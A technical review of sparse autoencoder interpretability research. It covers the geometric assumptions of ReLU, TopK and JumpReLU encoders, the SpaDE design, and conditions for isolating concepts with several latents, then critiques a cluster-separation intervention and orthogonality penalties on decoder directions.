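For a ReLU SAE, S contains every code without negative entries. If v = (2, −1, 0.5), the closest such code is (2, 0, 0.5). For a TopK SAE, a code can also have at most k non-zero entries, so with k = 1 the closest code is (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function, each of which is a projection after a shift. Training an SAE is therefore a restricted form of sparse coding, limited to the codes its encoder can produce.

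The encoder also determines each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent is active. A ReLU latent with encoder direction e and offset b is active wherever e · x + b is positive. This region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent's receptive field is also a half-space, with the boundary shifted by the threshold. One such latent can match a concept exactly only if the concept is linearly separable from everything else.

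A TopK latent must also have one of the k largest readings. If the latents have no offsets, doubling an activation doubles every reading and leaves their order unchanged, so whether a latent fires depends only on the activation's direction. The latent's receptive field is a union of pyramids with their tips at the origin. If the SAE first subtracts a fixed point from every activation, the tips are at that point instead. TopK therefore assumes that different concepts lie at different angles. Because k is the same for every activation, TopK also assumes that all concepts need the same number of latents.

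Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier evidence that concepts in real models don't always fit these assumptions. Some features depend on an activation's length. Features also differ in how many dimensions they need. The days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other features need only one.

### Clusters that no half-space can isolate

The first experiment used six clusters of points in a plane, each standing for one concept. Their centres are spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, alternately at distance 1 and distance 3. Each cluster has a standard deviation of about 0.15 in every direction. The three outer clusters are linearly separable. The three inner ones are not, because they lie inside the triangle formed by the outer centres, and any half-plane that contains an inner centre also contains at least one outer centre.

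Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 latents at several levels of sparsity and scored how well single latents matched each cluster. Precision is the share of the points activating a latent that belong to the cluster, and recall is the share of the cluster's points that activate it. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one. The cluster layout explains the lower score, because a latent pointing straight at an inner cluster also fires on the two outer clusters beside it. Its recall is 1, but only a third of the points that activate it belong to the right cluster, so its F1 is 0.5. A latent that fires on a tilted half-plane could exclude one neighbour and score about 0.67, so 0.5 is not a strict limit.

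The TopK SAEs had similar, somewhat poor scores on both clusters, although their best latent captured the outer cluster quite well. This is surprising because the six clusters are clearly separated by angle, as TopK requires. When data meet an encoder's assumption, a good latent is possible, but training may not find it.

All of these scores measure how cleanly latents match concepts. Reconstruction error was similar across all the designs at the end of training. At high L0, the TopK SAEs had much lower error than the others because they used two latents as perpendicular axes for the whole plane. Two axes can describe any point but do not identify any cluster. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a plain-language account of this work, that sparsity-reconstruction plots are not enough to compare how well SAEs extract concepts. Chanin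 and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, in which the correct dictionary had the higher error, supports the same conclusion.

### Concepts with different numbers of dimensions

The second experiment concerns reconstruction. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a cluster's points vary. Each cluster had the same total variance, spread evenly over its intrinsic dimensions. The SAEs had 512 latents, and k ranged from 4 to 256, doubling at each step.

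The error measure was the fraction of variance unexplained, computed separately for each cluster. For TopK SAEs, this error fell below 20% only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The 6-dimensional cluster, for example, needed k = 8. With k = 32, a TopK SAE reconstructed the three simplest clusters well and the other two badly, and it used as many latents for the 6-dimensional cluster as for the 126-dimensional one. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and their error stayed below 20% for nearly all clusters and settings.

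A fixed k probably doesn't fully explain TopK's high error. Suppose an SAE has two opposite latents for each of the 126 dimensions, using 252 of its 512 latents. If k is half a cluster's dimension, TopK keeps the larger half of a point's coordinates. In an evenly spread Gaussian cluster, the smaller half holds only about 7% of the variance, so the error should be far below 20%. This estimate ignores the differences between cluster centres, but it suggests that the trained SAEs had learned a poor dictionary or encoder for the task. The test is also coarse because each dimension is two less than a power of two, so each cluster is tested with a k just above its dimension and one at roughly half to two thirds of it.

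BatchTopK, where k is only an average, should partly remedy the problem, but Hindupur and colleagues did not test it.

### SpaDE

Hindupur and colleagues designed the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, or SpaDE, to handle both concepts that aren't linearly separable and concepts of different dimensions. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in activation space. The encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype and computes

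yᵢ = −β‖x − wᵢ‖²,

where β is a positive scale that the SAE learns. It then projects the list of yᵢ onto the simplex, the set of codes that have no negative entries and sum to 1. This projection, called sparsemax, gives

zᵢ = max(yᵢ − ȳ + 1/a, 0),

where a is the number of active latents and ȳ is the average of yᵢ over them.

Take β = 1 and three prototypes at squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 3 from the activation. The first two latents are active, and the third is not because its prototype is too far away. ȳ is −0.35, and the code is (0.65, 0.35, 0). If the squared distances were instead 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, all three latents would be active, with values of about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.27. An activation therefore uses one latent when it is close to one prototype and far from the rest, and many when it is at similar distances from many prototypes. A larger β makes the codes sparser. With β = 4, the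 code in the first example would be (1, 0, 0).

SpaDE's code sums to 1, so its reconstruction is a weighted average of decoder columns, apart from any fixed offset. The columns act as points rather than directions and need not have length 1. Weighted averages of s fixed points span at most s − 1 dimensions, so higher-dimensional concepts need more active latents. At one training setting in the five-cluster experiment, SpaDE's L0 on each cluster nearly equalled that cluster's dimension.

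SpaDE's decoder can still represent ordinary sparse codes. Hindupur and colleagues show this by scaling down all the activations until every code sums to at most 1, then adding a decoder column of zeros to take up the remainder. They prove that these codes exist, but not that SpaDE's encoder would find them.

An L1 penalty would have no effect on SpaDE, since the sum of the latent values never changes. SpaDE uses a distance-weighted penalty instead, taken from an earlier sparse-coding method called K-Deep Simplex:

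Σ zᵢ‖x − wᵢ‖²

The penalty is small when the active prototypes lie close to the activation. It makes codes sparser by discouraging the use of distant prototypes, and it pulls active prototypes towards the data. The fixed sum also avoids shrinkage.

SpaDE is closer to an ordinary SAE than its use of distances suggests. The squared distance expands to ‖x‖² − 2wᵢ · x + ‖wᵢ‖², and the term ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so it cancels when sparsemax subtracts the average. This leaves a linear function of x plus an offset that depends on the prototype's length. Hindupur and colleagues show that, while the set of active latents stays fixed, SpaDE behaves exactly like a ReLU SAE that measures directions from the average of the active prototypes. Its receptive fields get their flexible shapes from these offsets and from competition between latents.

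On the six clusters in the plane, SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 for both the inner and the outer cluster. It also split one cluster into two groups. Hindupur and colleagues warn that a code that is too sparse can produce such overly specialised latents, and they do not claim that SpaDE is the best design for every purpose. SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and its latents may respond to several concepts when distance does not separate them.

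All the concepts in their experiments are also mutually exclusive, since a point belongs to one cluster, a word has one part of speech, and an image has one class. A token in a large language model, however, is assumed to have many features at once. Hindupur and colleagues think their argument about encoder assumptions still applies when concepts overlap, but say the expected pattern of latents firing together may differ.

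### Tests on a small language model and an image model

For the formal-language test, Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar resembling English. They then trained SAEs with 256 latents on its 128-dimensional activations. The concepts were parts of speech, which form visible clusters in these activations.

SpaDE's best latents matched parts of speech perfectly, with an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best L0 varied between parts of speech. In every design except SpaDE, some latents for different parts of speech tended to fire together. The comparison favoured the older designs in one way, because each was shown at its best setting from a sweep, while SpaDE used settings chosen on the artificial clusters. TopK needed different values of k to bring reconstruction error below 5% for different parts of speech, as expected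 from its fixed sparsity.

The image test used the vision model DINOv2 and Imagenette, a set of images from ten classes such as church, chain saw and tench (a fish). The SAEs were unusually narrow, with 200 latents for 768-dimensional activations. SpaDE had the highest F1 scores for all ten classes and a perfect score for four of them. Its latents also responded to parts of objects, including fins, faces and windows. Latents for different classes fired together in all the designs, though in SpaDE this happened only for certain pairs.

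SpaDE's latents matched these labels better, as measured by F1, but this does not show that SpaDE reconstructs real activations better at equal sparsity. For the image test, Hindupur and colleagues chose each design's learning rate based on reconstruction, then compared F1 scores.

### Isolating a concept with several latents

Two ReLU latents together may isolate a concept that no single latent can. In the six-cluster example, one latent's half-plane can contain an inner cluster and its outer neighbour on the left, while another's contains the same inner cluster and its neighbour on the right. Each latent alone has an F1 of about 0.67 for the inner cluster. Both fire together almost only on that cluster, so the pair identifies it nearly perfectly.

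Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) give exact conditions for this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as a set C of activations and call the remaining activations D. The conditions use convex hulls. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains the set and every line segment between points in the region.

- **One ReLU latent** can separate C from D exactly when their convex hulls don't touch.
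- **Several ReLU latents firing together** can separate C from D exactly when the convex hull of C doesn't touch D itself.

Both conditions count the boundary as part of D's side. The second condition is weaker because each latent needs to exclude only some of the points in D. However, if all the latents fire on C, they must also fire on everything in its convex hull, because half-spaces and their intersections are convex. No number of ReLU latents firing together can therefore isolate a ring-shaped concept if another concept lies in the middle of the ring.

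Separating a concept from known data is also easier than enclosing it tightly, and the difference matters for activations unlike any in the training set. For a smooth convex concept in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues prove that m suitably chosen latents can reduce the enclosure error to order m^(−2/(r − 1)). Halving this bound takes twice as many latents in 3 dimensions and about 180 times as many in 16.

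These conditions do not carry over directly to TopK, where a latent with a positive reading is inactive if k others have higher readings. This can make the latent miss part of its concept, but it can also remove false detections. Suppose three latents have the readings 1, x + 2 and 2 − x along a line, and k = 2. The first latent is active at x = −2 and x = 2 but not at x = 0, so its receptive field has a gap in the middle. A single TopK latent can therefore have a more complicated boundary than a ReLU latent, because its boundary also depends on the other latents' readings.

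### Easy and hard concepts in real data

Zhang and colleagues tested these ideas on Imagenette images, represented by the vision model DINOv3, and on sentences from Yelp reviews labelled with one to five stars. To check whether convex hulls overlap, they fitted a support vector machine, here a classifier with a flat boundary, to each pair of concepts. If the boundary separates all the points, the hulls do not overlap. They also tested each concept against all the others combined, which is stricter because one boundary has to exclude every other concept.

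In this stricter test, tench and one-star reviews had the lowest error, and chain saw and four-star reviews had the highest. Tench was almost perfectly separable, with an error of about 1 in 100,000, so a single good latent for it was possible, but the SAEs did not always learn one. In one case study with a dictionary 16 times as wide as the activations, the best single ReLU latent for tench had an F1 of 0.446, and five latents together reached 0.768. For one-star reviews, using three latents instead of one raised the F1 from 0.541 to 0.590.

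So a concept that needs several latents is not necessarily hard to separate. Zhang and colleagues also found this in artificial data. For one cluster that a single half-space could isolate, a badly aligned ReLU dictionary scored 0.475 with one latent and 0.996 with three. For a cluster surrounded by others, seven ReLU latents raised the score from 0.405 to 0.887. These figures come from the best of ten training runs, and results varied considerably between runs.

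On Imagenette, the support vector machine had an F1 of about 0.998, against 0.897 for the best combination of TopK latents and 0.752 for ReLU. The comparison favors the support vector machine, which learned from labels and was scored on its own training data, but the gap is large. It also weakens Hindupur and colleagues' inference that uneven ReLU scores across image classes are a sign that some classes are less linearly separable than others. The autoencoder may instead have drawn poor boundaries for classes that a flat boundary can separate. The two studies used different vision models, so this result does not refute the inference.

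TopK did better here than on the clusters in the plane. ReLU SAEs scored best with several latents on 13 of the 15 concepts in the two datasets, but on 12 of the 15, the best score from either design came from a single TopK latent. In very sparse SAEs, combining latents usually lowered F1, because different latents covered different parts of a concept and few points activated all of them. At higher L0, individual latents fired more broadly, and isolating a concept took more of them.

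An SAE can detect a concept that was absent from its training data. After Zhang and colleagues removed all tench images from training, the best combination of TopK latents still identified tench with an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single latent trained with those images. A ReLU combination scored 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.61.

### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

Zhang and colleagues also studied 36 ReLU and TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a large language model. The concepts were the first letters of 168,964 tokens from the model's vocabulary. Linear classifiers identified the first letter from the activations with 95.8% accuracy, so flat boundaries separated these concepts well.

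For each letter, the researchers looked for the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. At least 70% of the tokens activating that latent started with the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for B, for instance, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Many of these latents tended to fire on tokens with the letter in second place, so they seemed to detect something like "this letter near the start" instead of the first letter.

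This test also bears on feature absorption in TopK SAEs. When a latent for a letter failed to fire on one of that letter's tokens, its pre-activation was usually positive, which means its linear boundary had put the token on the correct side. In those cases, the latent didn't fire because k other latents had larger pre-activations.

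## Does moving clusters of latent codes apart reduce reconstruction error?

Separability can also describe an SAE's codes. If the codes of related tokens form clusters, one can measure how far apart the clusters lie in code space, which has one dimension for every latent. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, claim that moving such clusters apart causes an SAE to reconstruct activations more accurately. They recommend adding geometric constraints to SAEs for this reason. (They are not the team that studied dense latents.)

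The experiment moved the clusters in directions chosen to reduce the error, so it does not show that moving them apart reduces the error. The clusters did move apart, but the distance between codes can grow without changing the reconstruction. The angles between decoder directions, a different kind of separation, stayed fixed.

### The SAEs and the prompts

Sun and colleagues trained no SAEs of their own. They used three existing ones, all for the residual stream in the later layers of a language model:

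| Model | Layer | Entries per activation | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 768 | 32,768 |
| Pythia-70M | 5 | 512 | 32,768 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19 | 2,304 | 65,536 |

For the three main concepts, the researchers wrote 60 prompts about months, 35 about weekdays and 72 about the first twelve chemical elements. Some prompts were single words, and the rest were short sentences such as "June marks midyear." They filtered out prepositions, conjunctions and other tokens they considered irrelevant. The results therefore come from a few hundred token positions per concept, in text much simpler and more repetitive than ordinary writing.

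### Ranks under noise

Sun and colleagues first test whether the codes for one concept lie on a single smooth surface or on a stratified manifold, which is made of several pieces with different numbers of dimensions. They built a tool for this, the SAE Manifold Analyzer (SAEMA), which uses the rank of a matrix, the number of independent directions that its rows span.

The codes for a concept form a three-way table of prompts, token positions and latents. SAEMA flattens this table into a matrix F in three ways, with one row per prompt, per position or per latent. (It keeps at most 2,048 latents, to save computation.) For each matrix it computes

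S = FFᵀ + εI, with ε = 10⁻⁵,

and counts the singular values of S that exceed a threshold. The threshold is the lower quartile of all singular values larger than a millionth of the largest one. SAEMA then adds random noise to the activations, encodes them again and repeats the count, with a standard deviation of up to 10. Sun and colleagues argue that the three ranks would stay constant if the codes lay on one smooth surface.

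The ranks for prompts and positions did stay constant, but the rank for latents rose. For the concept of months, it rose from 146 to 360 in GPT-2 and from 118 to 237 in Gemma. The average increase over the three main concepts was 141% for GPT-2 and 57% for Pythia. Sun and colleagues report 142% for Gemma, but the ranks they list give 94%. Six other concepts, including colours and planets, showed the same pattern.

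This is weak evidence about how SAEs organise concepts. Because the threshold discards about a quarter of the non-negligible singular values, the rank for prompts is always about three quarters of the number of prompts: 45 of 60, 26 of 35 and 54 of 72. Noise does not change the number of prompts, so it could barely change this rank. Noise does activate more latents, so the rank for latents can rise until it reaches a similar ceiling. On the month prompts, this rank stops at 360 for both GPT-2 and Pythia, which is three quarters of 480 and consistent with 60 prompts of eight positions each.

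An SAE with random directions would probably show the same rise, but Sun and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their conclusion is also nearly true by definition, because codes with the same active latents lie on one flat piece of code space, and codes with other active latents lie on other pieces, often with a different number of dimensions.

### Clusters before and after encoding

The second analysis compares the activations with their codes. Sun and colleagues call one cluster of codes a local representation, and all the clusters for a concept together its global representation. They found the clusters as follows:

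1. They scaled every activation and every code to length 1.
2. They reduced each set to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
3. They grouped the points with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions containing at least ten points and leaves outliers unassigned.

They then measured each cluster's intrinsic dimension and its Betti 0, the number of connected components (separate pieces) in the cluster. They also measured the clusters' overall layout by spanning-tree weight, the total length of the shortest set of lines that links all the cluster centres.

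| Model and concept | Clusters | Components per cluster | Spanning-tree weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, months | 22 → 18 | 21.09 → 26.11 | 196.6 → 101.2 |
| GPT-2, weekdays | 9 → 9 | 25.67 → 26.00 | 94.6 → 73.6 |
| GPT-2, elements | 27 → 23 | 30.74 → 36.74 | 119.9 → 130.5 |
| Pythia, months | 18 → 17 | 26.67 → 28.24 | 165.1 → 91.0 |
| Pythia, weekdays | 6 → 8 | 35.83 → 27.38 | 59.3 → 55.2 |
| Pythia, elements | 22 → 26 | 34.55 → 27.19 | 96.8 → 74.8 |
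| Gemma, months | 21 → 18 | 18.81 → 22.00 | 199.3 → 113.8 |
| Gemma, weekdays | 8 → 6 | 28.88 → 39.67 | 80.5 → 67.7 |
| Gemma, elements | 23 → 22 | 26.45 → 27.43 | 172.7 → 102.3 |

Encoding reduced the spanning-tree weight in eight of the nine cases, so the overall layout became more compact. The number of components rose in seven cases and the average intrinsic dimension rose in eight, although Sun and colleagues count seven for the latter. They infer that encoding splits each cluster into more distinct parts, so that features overlap less, and suggest that this explains how SAEs separate features.

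The component counts do not support this. For months in Pythia, multiplying the number of clusters by the components per cluster gives 480 both before and after encoding. In the other rows the product changes by at most 7%. This would happen if nearly every point counted as its own component, making the measure the average cluster size. The measure rose when there were fewer clusters and fell in the only two cases where there were more. The total of 480 also equals the number of positions in 60 prompts padded to eight tokens, so the filtered tokens may have stayed in the data as blanks.

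The evidence for compression is stronger. A tree that links fewer centres has fewer lines, which by itself lowers the total length, but the average line also became shorter in seven of the nine cases. The exceptions are elements in GPT-2, where it grew from 4.6 to 5.9, and weekdays in Gemma, where it grew from 11.5 to 13.5. However, these lengths come from separate UMAP maps of the activations and the codes. UMAP does not reliably preserve distances between far-apart clusters, so lengths in the two maps are not strictly comparable.

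### The intervention

If encoding squeezes the clusters together, moving them apart again might recover some of the lost accuracy. Sun and colleagues tested this by changing the codes after encoding:

1. They averaged the codes in each cluster to find its centre, cᵢ.
2. They shifted the centre by α times a gradient, and moved every code in the cluster by the same amount. The step size α ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.
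3. They passed the shifted codes through the unchanged decoder and measured the squared error against the original activations.

They chose the shifts to reduce the loss

L = d_GW + MSE,

where MSE is the mean squared error and d_GW is a Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the shapes of two sets of points. Let D(i, j) be the distance between codes i and j before the shift, divided by the largest such distance, and let D′ be the same table after the shift. Then

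d_GW = min over π of Σ |D(i, j) − D′(i′, j′)| π(i, i′) π(j, j′).

Here π matches the codes before the shift to the codes after it, and may split one code's weight among several partners. The term is zero if some matching makes the two tables agree. Because each table is divided by its largest entry, a shift that doubles every distance between codes still gives zero. The term therefore discourages changes in the shape of the layout but does not reward separation.

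To measure separation, Sun and colleagues used the average Euclidean distance between pairs of cluster centres (AEDP):

AEDP = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖,

where K is the number of clusters and the sum runs over all pairs. Three centres at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another have an AEDP of 4.

These are the results for weekdays. Before the shift, the AEDP was 11.58 for GPT-2, 7.46 for Pythia and 774.53 for Gemma.

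| α | GPT-2 error | GPT-2 AEDP | Pythia error | Pythia AEDP | Gemma error | Gemma AEDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.04 | 12.38 | 536.59 | 8.48 | 41.36 | 888.30 |
| 0.8 | 54.19 | 13.25 | 460.20 | 9.79 | 39.24 | 978.66 |
| 1.0 | 52.69 | 14.29 | 440.71 | 10.84 | 36.56 | 1,071.95 |
| 1.2 | 51.97 | 15.29 | 386.57 | 12.02 | 36.09 | 1,124.52 |
| 1.5 | 48.34 | 16.91 | 331.07 | 13.89 | 37.96 | 1,241.20 |

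Larger steps generally coincided with a larger AEDP and a lower error. The error fell most for months in Pythia, from 470.77 at the smallest step to 247.75 at the largest. For elements in Gemma, it fell only from 41.23 to 40.23. Sun and colleagues report correlations between AEDP and error of −0.89 for GPT-2, −0.97 for Pythia and −0.93 for Gemma.

They also say that all nine combinations of model and concept follow the trend, but two of the Gemma combinations depart from it at the largest step. For weekdays, the error rises from 36.09 to 37.96 even though the clusters keep moving apart. For elements, the AEDP falls from 727.67 to 699.76 and the error rises slightly.

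It is unclear which rows the correlations cover. Across all 15 rows for each model, they are −0.37, −0.68 and −0.81. Pooling the concepts weakens them because each concept starts with a different error and AEDP. Within a single concept, the correlation can be very strong, such as −0.99 for months in GPT-2, but it is then calculated from only five points.

### Why the error fell

The squared error makes up about 99% or more of the loss in every row, since d_GW is at most 0.42 and the error is at least 36. Sun and colleagues were in effect choosing shifts that reduce the error, so the procedure should lower it whether or not separation matters.

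A short calculation shows what such a shift can do. Let r̄ be the average of x − x̂ over the tokens in one cluster, which is the part of the error they have in common. Moving all their codes by δ adds Dδ to every reconstruction, where D is now the decoder matrix. The average squared error then changes by

‖r̄ − Dδ‖² − ‖r̄‖².

The best shift δ makes Dδ equal to r̄, the shared part of the error, and lowers the error by ‖r̄‖². Such a shift almost always exists because an SAE has far more decoder directions than the activation has dimensions. The reduction does not depend on the distance to other clusters.

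Correcting reconstruction error can move clusters of latent codes apart or closer together, depending on the kind of error. Suppose an SAE has two perpendicular decoder directions and two clusters centred at (3, 0) and (0, 3). If shrinkage has lowered the active values from a correct value of 3.4, the correction increases the distance between the centres from 4.24 to 4.81. If the SAE instead overestimates the active values, giving 3.4 when the correct value is 3, the correction brings the centres closer together. The error falls by the same amount in both cases.

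There is also a simple reason why AEDP rises with the step size. In a space with 32,768 dimensions, two clusters' shifts will usually be almost perpendicular to the line between their centres. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance then grows by an amount proportional to α². The reported values for GPT-2 and Pythia fit this closely:

AEDP² ≈ AEDP₀² + 65α²,

where AEDP₀ is the value before the shift. For months in GPT-2 and α = 1.5, the formula gives √(10.50² + 146.25) ≈ 16.02, and the reported value is 16.01. It comes within 3% of all 30 values for the two models, using the same constant for each model and concept, even though the errors differ by up to a factor of ten. (The Gemma values do not follow it.)

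For these two models, then, AEDP is little more than a measure of step size. It correlates with the error mainly because a longer step in an error-reducing direction reduces the error further, until it overshoots.

The experiment does suggest that related tokens share part of their reconstruction error. For month names in Pythia, the error at the largest step was 47% lower than at the smallest, although all the codes in a cluster moved by the same amount. This fits Engels and colleagues' finding that a linear function of the activation can typically predict about half of an SAE's error.

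### Moving codes apart without changing the reconstruction

Moving codes apart does not by itself reduce reconstruction error, because different codes can give the same reconstruction. In Nelson and colleagues' example, two codes about 1.8 apart both reconstruct e₁ + e₂ exactly. If two clusters were centred on these codes, moving them together or apart along the line between them would not change the error.

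A real SAE has many more such directions. The GPT-2 decoder maps 32,768 latent values to 768 output values, so at least 32,000 independent directions in code space have no effect on the output. An intervention that allows any latent value, including negative ones, could raise AEDP without limit along these directions without changing any reconstruction.

Accurate reconstruction requires some minimum distance between the codes of different activations. If (3, 0) and (−3, 0) have the same code, the decoder gives both the same reconstruction. The best shared reconstruction is (0, 0), with a squared error of 9 for each. More generally, the distance between two reconstructions is at most the distance between their codes multiplied by the most the decoder can stretch any distance, and this limit sets the minimum. To show that crowding causes the error in real SAEs, one would have to find codes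 closer together than this minimum, and Sun and colleagues did not test for that.

### The follow-up with a separation term

Sun and colleagues then replaced d_GW with a term that does reward separation:

L = 1/AEDP + MSE.

For the months of the year in GPT-2, raising α from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the reconstruction error from 58.16 to 49.72 and the separation term from 0.0883 to 0.0625. The separation term therefore accounts for about 0.3% of the fall in the loss. For Gemma, the term is even smaller, at 0.0021 or less.

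They acknowledge that the term contributes almost nothing, and treat this as support for their conclusion. They argue that the error dominates the loss and that minimizing the error pushes the clusters apart, so greater separation must cause the improvement. But this reverses cause and effect. Testing whether separation lowers the error requires changing the separation independently of the error. Here, minimizing the error determined the shifts, and the separation changed as a result.

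The two loss functions also gave nearly the same results for GPT-2 and Pythia. For months in Pythia at the largest step, the AEDP was 13.68 with the first loss and 13.72 with the second. One loss discourages changes in the layout and the other encourages separation, so this similarity suggests that neither geometric term had much influence.

The follow-up contains further exceptions for Gemma. Between the last two steps for elements, the AEDP rose from 648.64 to 945.88, by far the largest increase between neighbouring steps for that concept, but the error also rose, from 40.35 to 40.87. For weekdays, the error rose from 38.45 to 40.36 between the second and third steps, although the clusters also moved apart.

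The appendix describes the search for shifts differently from the main text. Its pseudocode moves the centres by α times a quantity named "random_grad", tries this ten times and keeps the codes with the lowest loss. Even if the directions were random, this would not be a random-direction control, because it selects an attempt by its error, whereas a control would keep every attempt.

### Sparsity and missing comparisons

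Even a real improvement in reconstruction would not ease the conflict between sparsity and accuracy if the shift made the codes less sparse. Sun and colleagues do not report L0 after the shift, but it probably rose sharply. The gradient of the squared error with respect to a latent is zero only if the latent's decoder direction is exactly perpendicular to the cluster's average error, so a gradient step would make almost every latent non-zero, and some of them negative. The pseudocode has no step that makes the codes sparse again.

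A low reconstruction error means very little when L0 is unlimited, because a code that uses enough independent decoder directions can reconstruct any activation perfectly. Sun and colleagues say they did not control the strength of the sparsity regularisation.

Three other comparisons are missing from the paper and its appendix:

- **The error before any shift.** The results start at α = 0.5, so they show that larger steps did better than smaller ones, but not how much any of them improved on the original SAE.
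- **Random shifts of the same length.** These would show how much AEDP rises, and what happens to the error, when the error does not guide the shifts.
- **New text.** The researchers fitted a separate shift to each cluster and measured the error on the same tokens. With about 27 tokens per cluster and 32,768 values in each shift, some of the improvement could be specific to those tokens.

They also compare the three SAEs and conclude that sparser ones reconstruct worse. But the comparison uses raw squared errors, which depend on the length of each model's activations. The sparsity figures are also doubtful. The figure for Pythia implies that fewer than one latent in 32,768 is active on an average token, which is hard to reconcile with the rank of 216 that SAEMA found for the same SAE's codes on months.

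### What a decisive experiment would need

A better test on existing SAEs would hold L0 fixed, for example by changing only the latents that are already active and keeping them positive. It would then compare shifts of equal length:

- shifts that move the clusters directly apart, chosen without looking at the error
- shifts in random directions
- shifts that reduce the error while AEDP stays constant
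- shifts that reduce the error while AEDP falls

If separation lowers the error, the first kind of shift should do better than random shifts, and the last two should do worse than error-reducing shifts with no restriction on AEDP. The test would also need to rule out shrinkage correction as the cause of any improvement, since multiplying every code by 1.1 raises AEDP by 10% and may also lower the error. The researchers would choose the shifts using one set of prompts and measure the error on another.

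To test whether separation is useful as a constraint, researchers would have to train SAEs with and without a separation term and compare them at equal L0. They would also need to fix the length of the decoder directions. Otherwise the SAE could double its latent values and halve those lengths, which would double AEDP without changing the reconstruction.

No one seems to have published a replication of the intervention by Sun and colleagues or a training experiment based on distances between clusters of codes. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders with penalties on overlapping decoder directions.

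## What does a penalty on overlapping decoder directions gain and cost?

A penalty on overlapping decoder directions can reduce feature absorption and make interventions on single latents succeed more often. Studies so far have not shown that the penalty itself lowers reconstruction error at equal sparsity. In the most detailed comparison on a language model, reconstruction was slightly worse with the penalty.

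Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, gave an early reason to care about overlap. An L1 penalty may lead latents to represent common combinations of features, such as "red square", instead of "red" and "square" separately. A latent for "red square" overlaps with the latents for "red" and "square", so penalizing overlap might discourage such combinations.

### The plain penalty

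The simplest version adds the squared cosines of all pairs of decoder directions to the reconstruction error:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)², summed over all pairs i < j,

where every dᵢ has length 1. The gradient of the penalty with respect to dᵢ is

2λ Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ) dⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i.

Training moves dᵢ against this gradient, which subtracts from dᵢ a small amount of every other direction, in proportion to its cosine with dᵢ. Pairs with a positive cosine move apart and pairs with a negative cosine move closer, so both approach a right angle. For a single pair at angle θ, the penalty is λcos²θ and its slope is −λ sin 2θ, so the push is strongest at 45 degrees and zero at 0 and 90 degrees. The penalty does not depend on the activation, so it acts equally on latents that often fire together and latents that never do.

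The Welch bound keeps the overlap penalty above zero when decoder directions outnumber dimensions. For 65,536 latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the average squared cosine between directions is at least 0.000419. Random directions average 0.000434, only 4% more, so the penalty can do little beyond removing overlap that training has added.

The sum of squared cosines is also a flawed measure of separation, because it can be at its minimum while every direction has an exact duplicate. For four directions in a plane, the minimum is 2. Directions at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees reach it, since four of the six pairs have a squared cosine of ½ and the other two are perpendicular. Two identical horizontal directions and two identical vertical ones also reach it, since each identical pair contributes 1 and the other pairs are perpendicular. The plain penalty therefore measures how evenly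 the whole dictionary covers the space.

### OrtSAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise only each latent's closest neighbour. At every training step, they divide the latents at random into chunks of 8,192 and compute

P = average over all latents i of (max dᵢ · dⱼ)²,

where the maximum runs over the other latents j in the same chunk. They add γP to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE, with γ = 0.25. In the four-direction example, with a single chunk, the duplicated directions give P = 1 and the evenly spread ones give P = 0.5, so this penalty does tell them apart. It also uses the largest cosine with its sign, so pairs of opposite directions, which SAEs often need for dense signals, are normally free.

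Comparing directions only within chunks reduces the computation. Comparing each of 65,536 directions with every other takes about 4.3 billion dot products per step, while eight chunks of 8,192 take about 0.54 billion. With the chunk size fixed, the computation grows linearly with dictionary size instead of quadratically. However, a latent and its closest neighbour share a chunk in only about one step out of eight. Korznikov and colleagues also tried computing the penalty every fifth step, with five times the weight, and got comparable results.

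A small example shows why this penalty should affect both composition (the merging of independent features into one latent) and reconstruction. Suppose every activation contains one colour, red or blue, and one shape, square or circle, and the four features are perpendicular with strength 1. A dictionary with one latent per feature has P = 0 and needs two active latents per activation. A dictionary with one latent per combination needs only one, but "red square" has a cosine of 0.5 with both "red circle" and "blue square", so P = 0.25. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly if two latents may be active. If only one may be active, the first dictionary loses half the squared length of each activation, while the second still reconstructs it perfectly. Because the penalty favours the dictionary that needs more active latents, it should reduce reconstruction accuracy somewhat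 when L0 is low.

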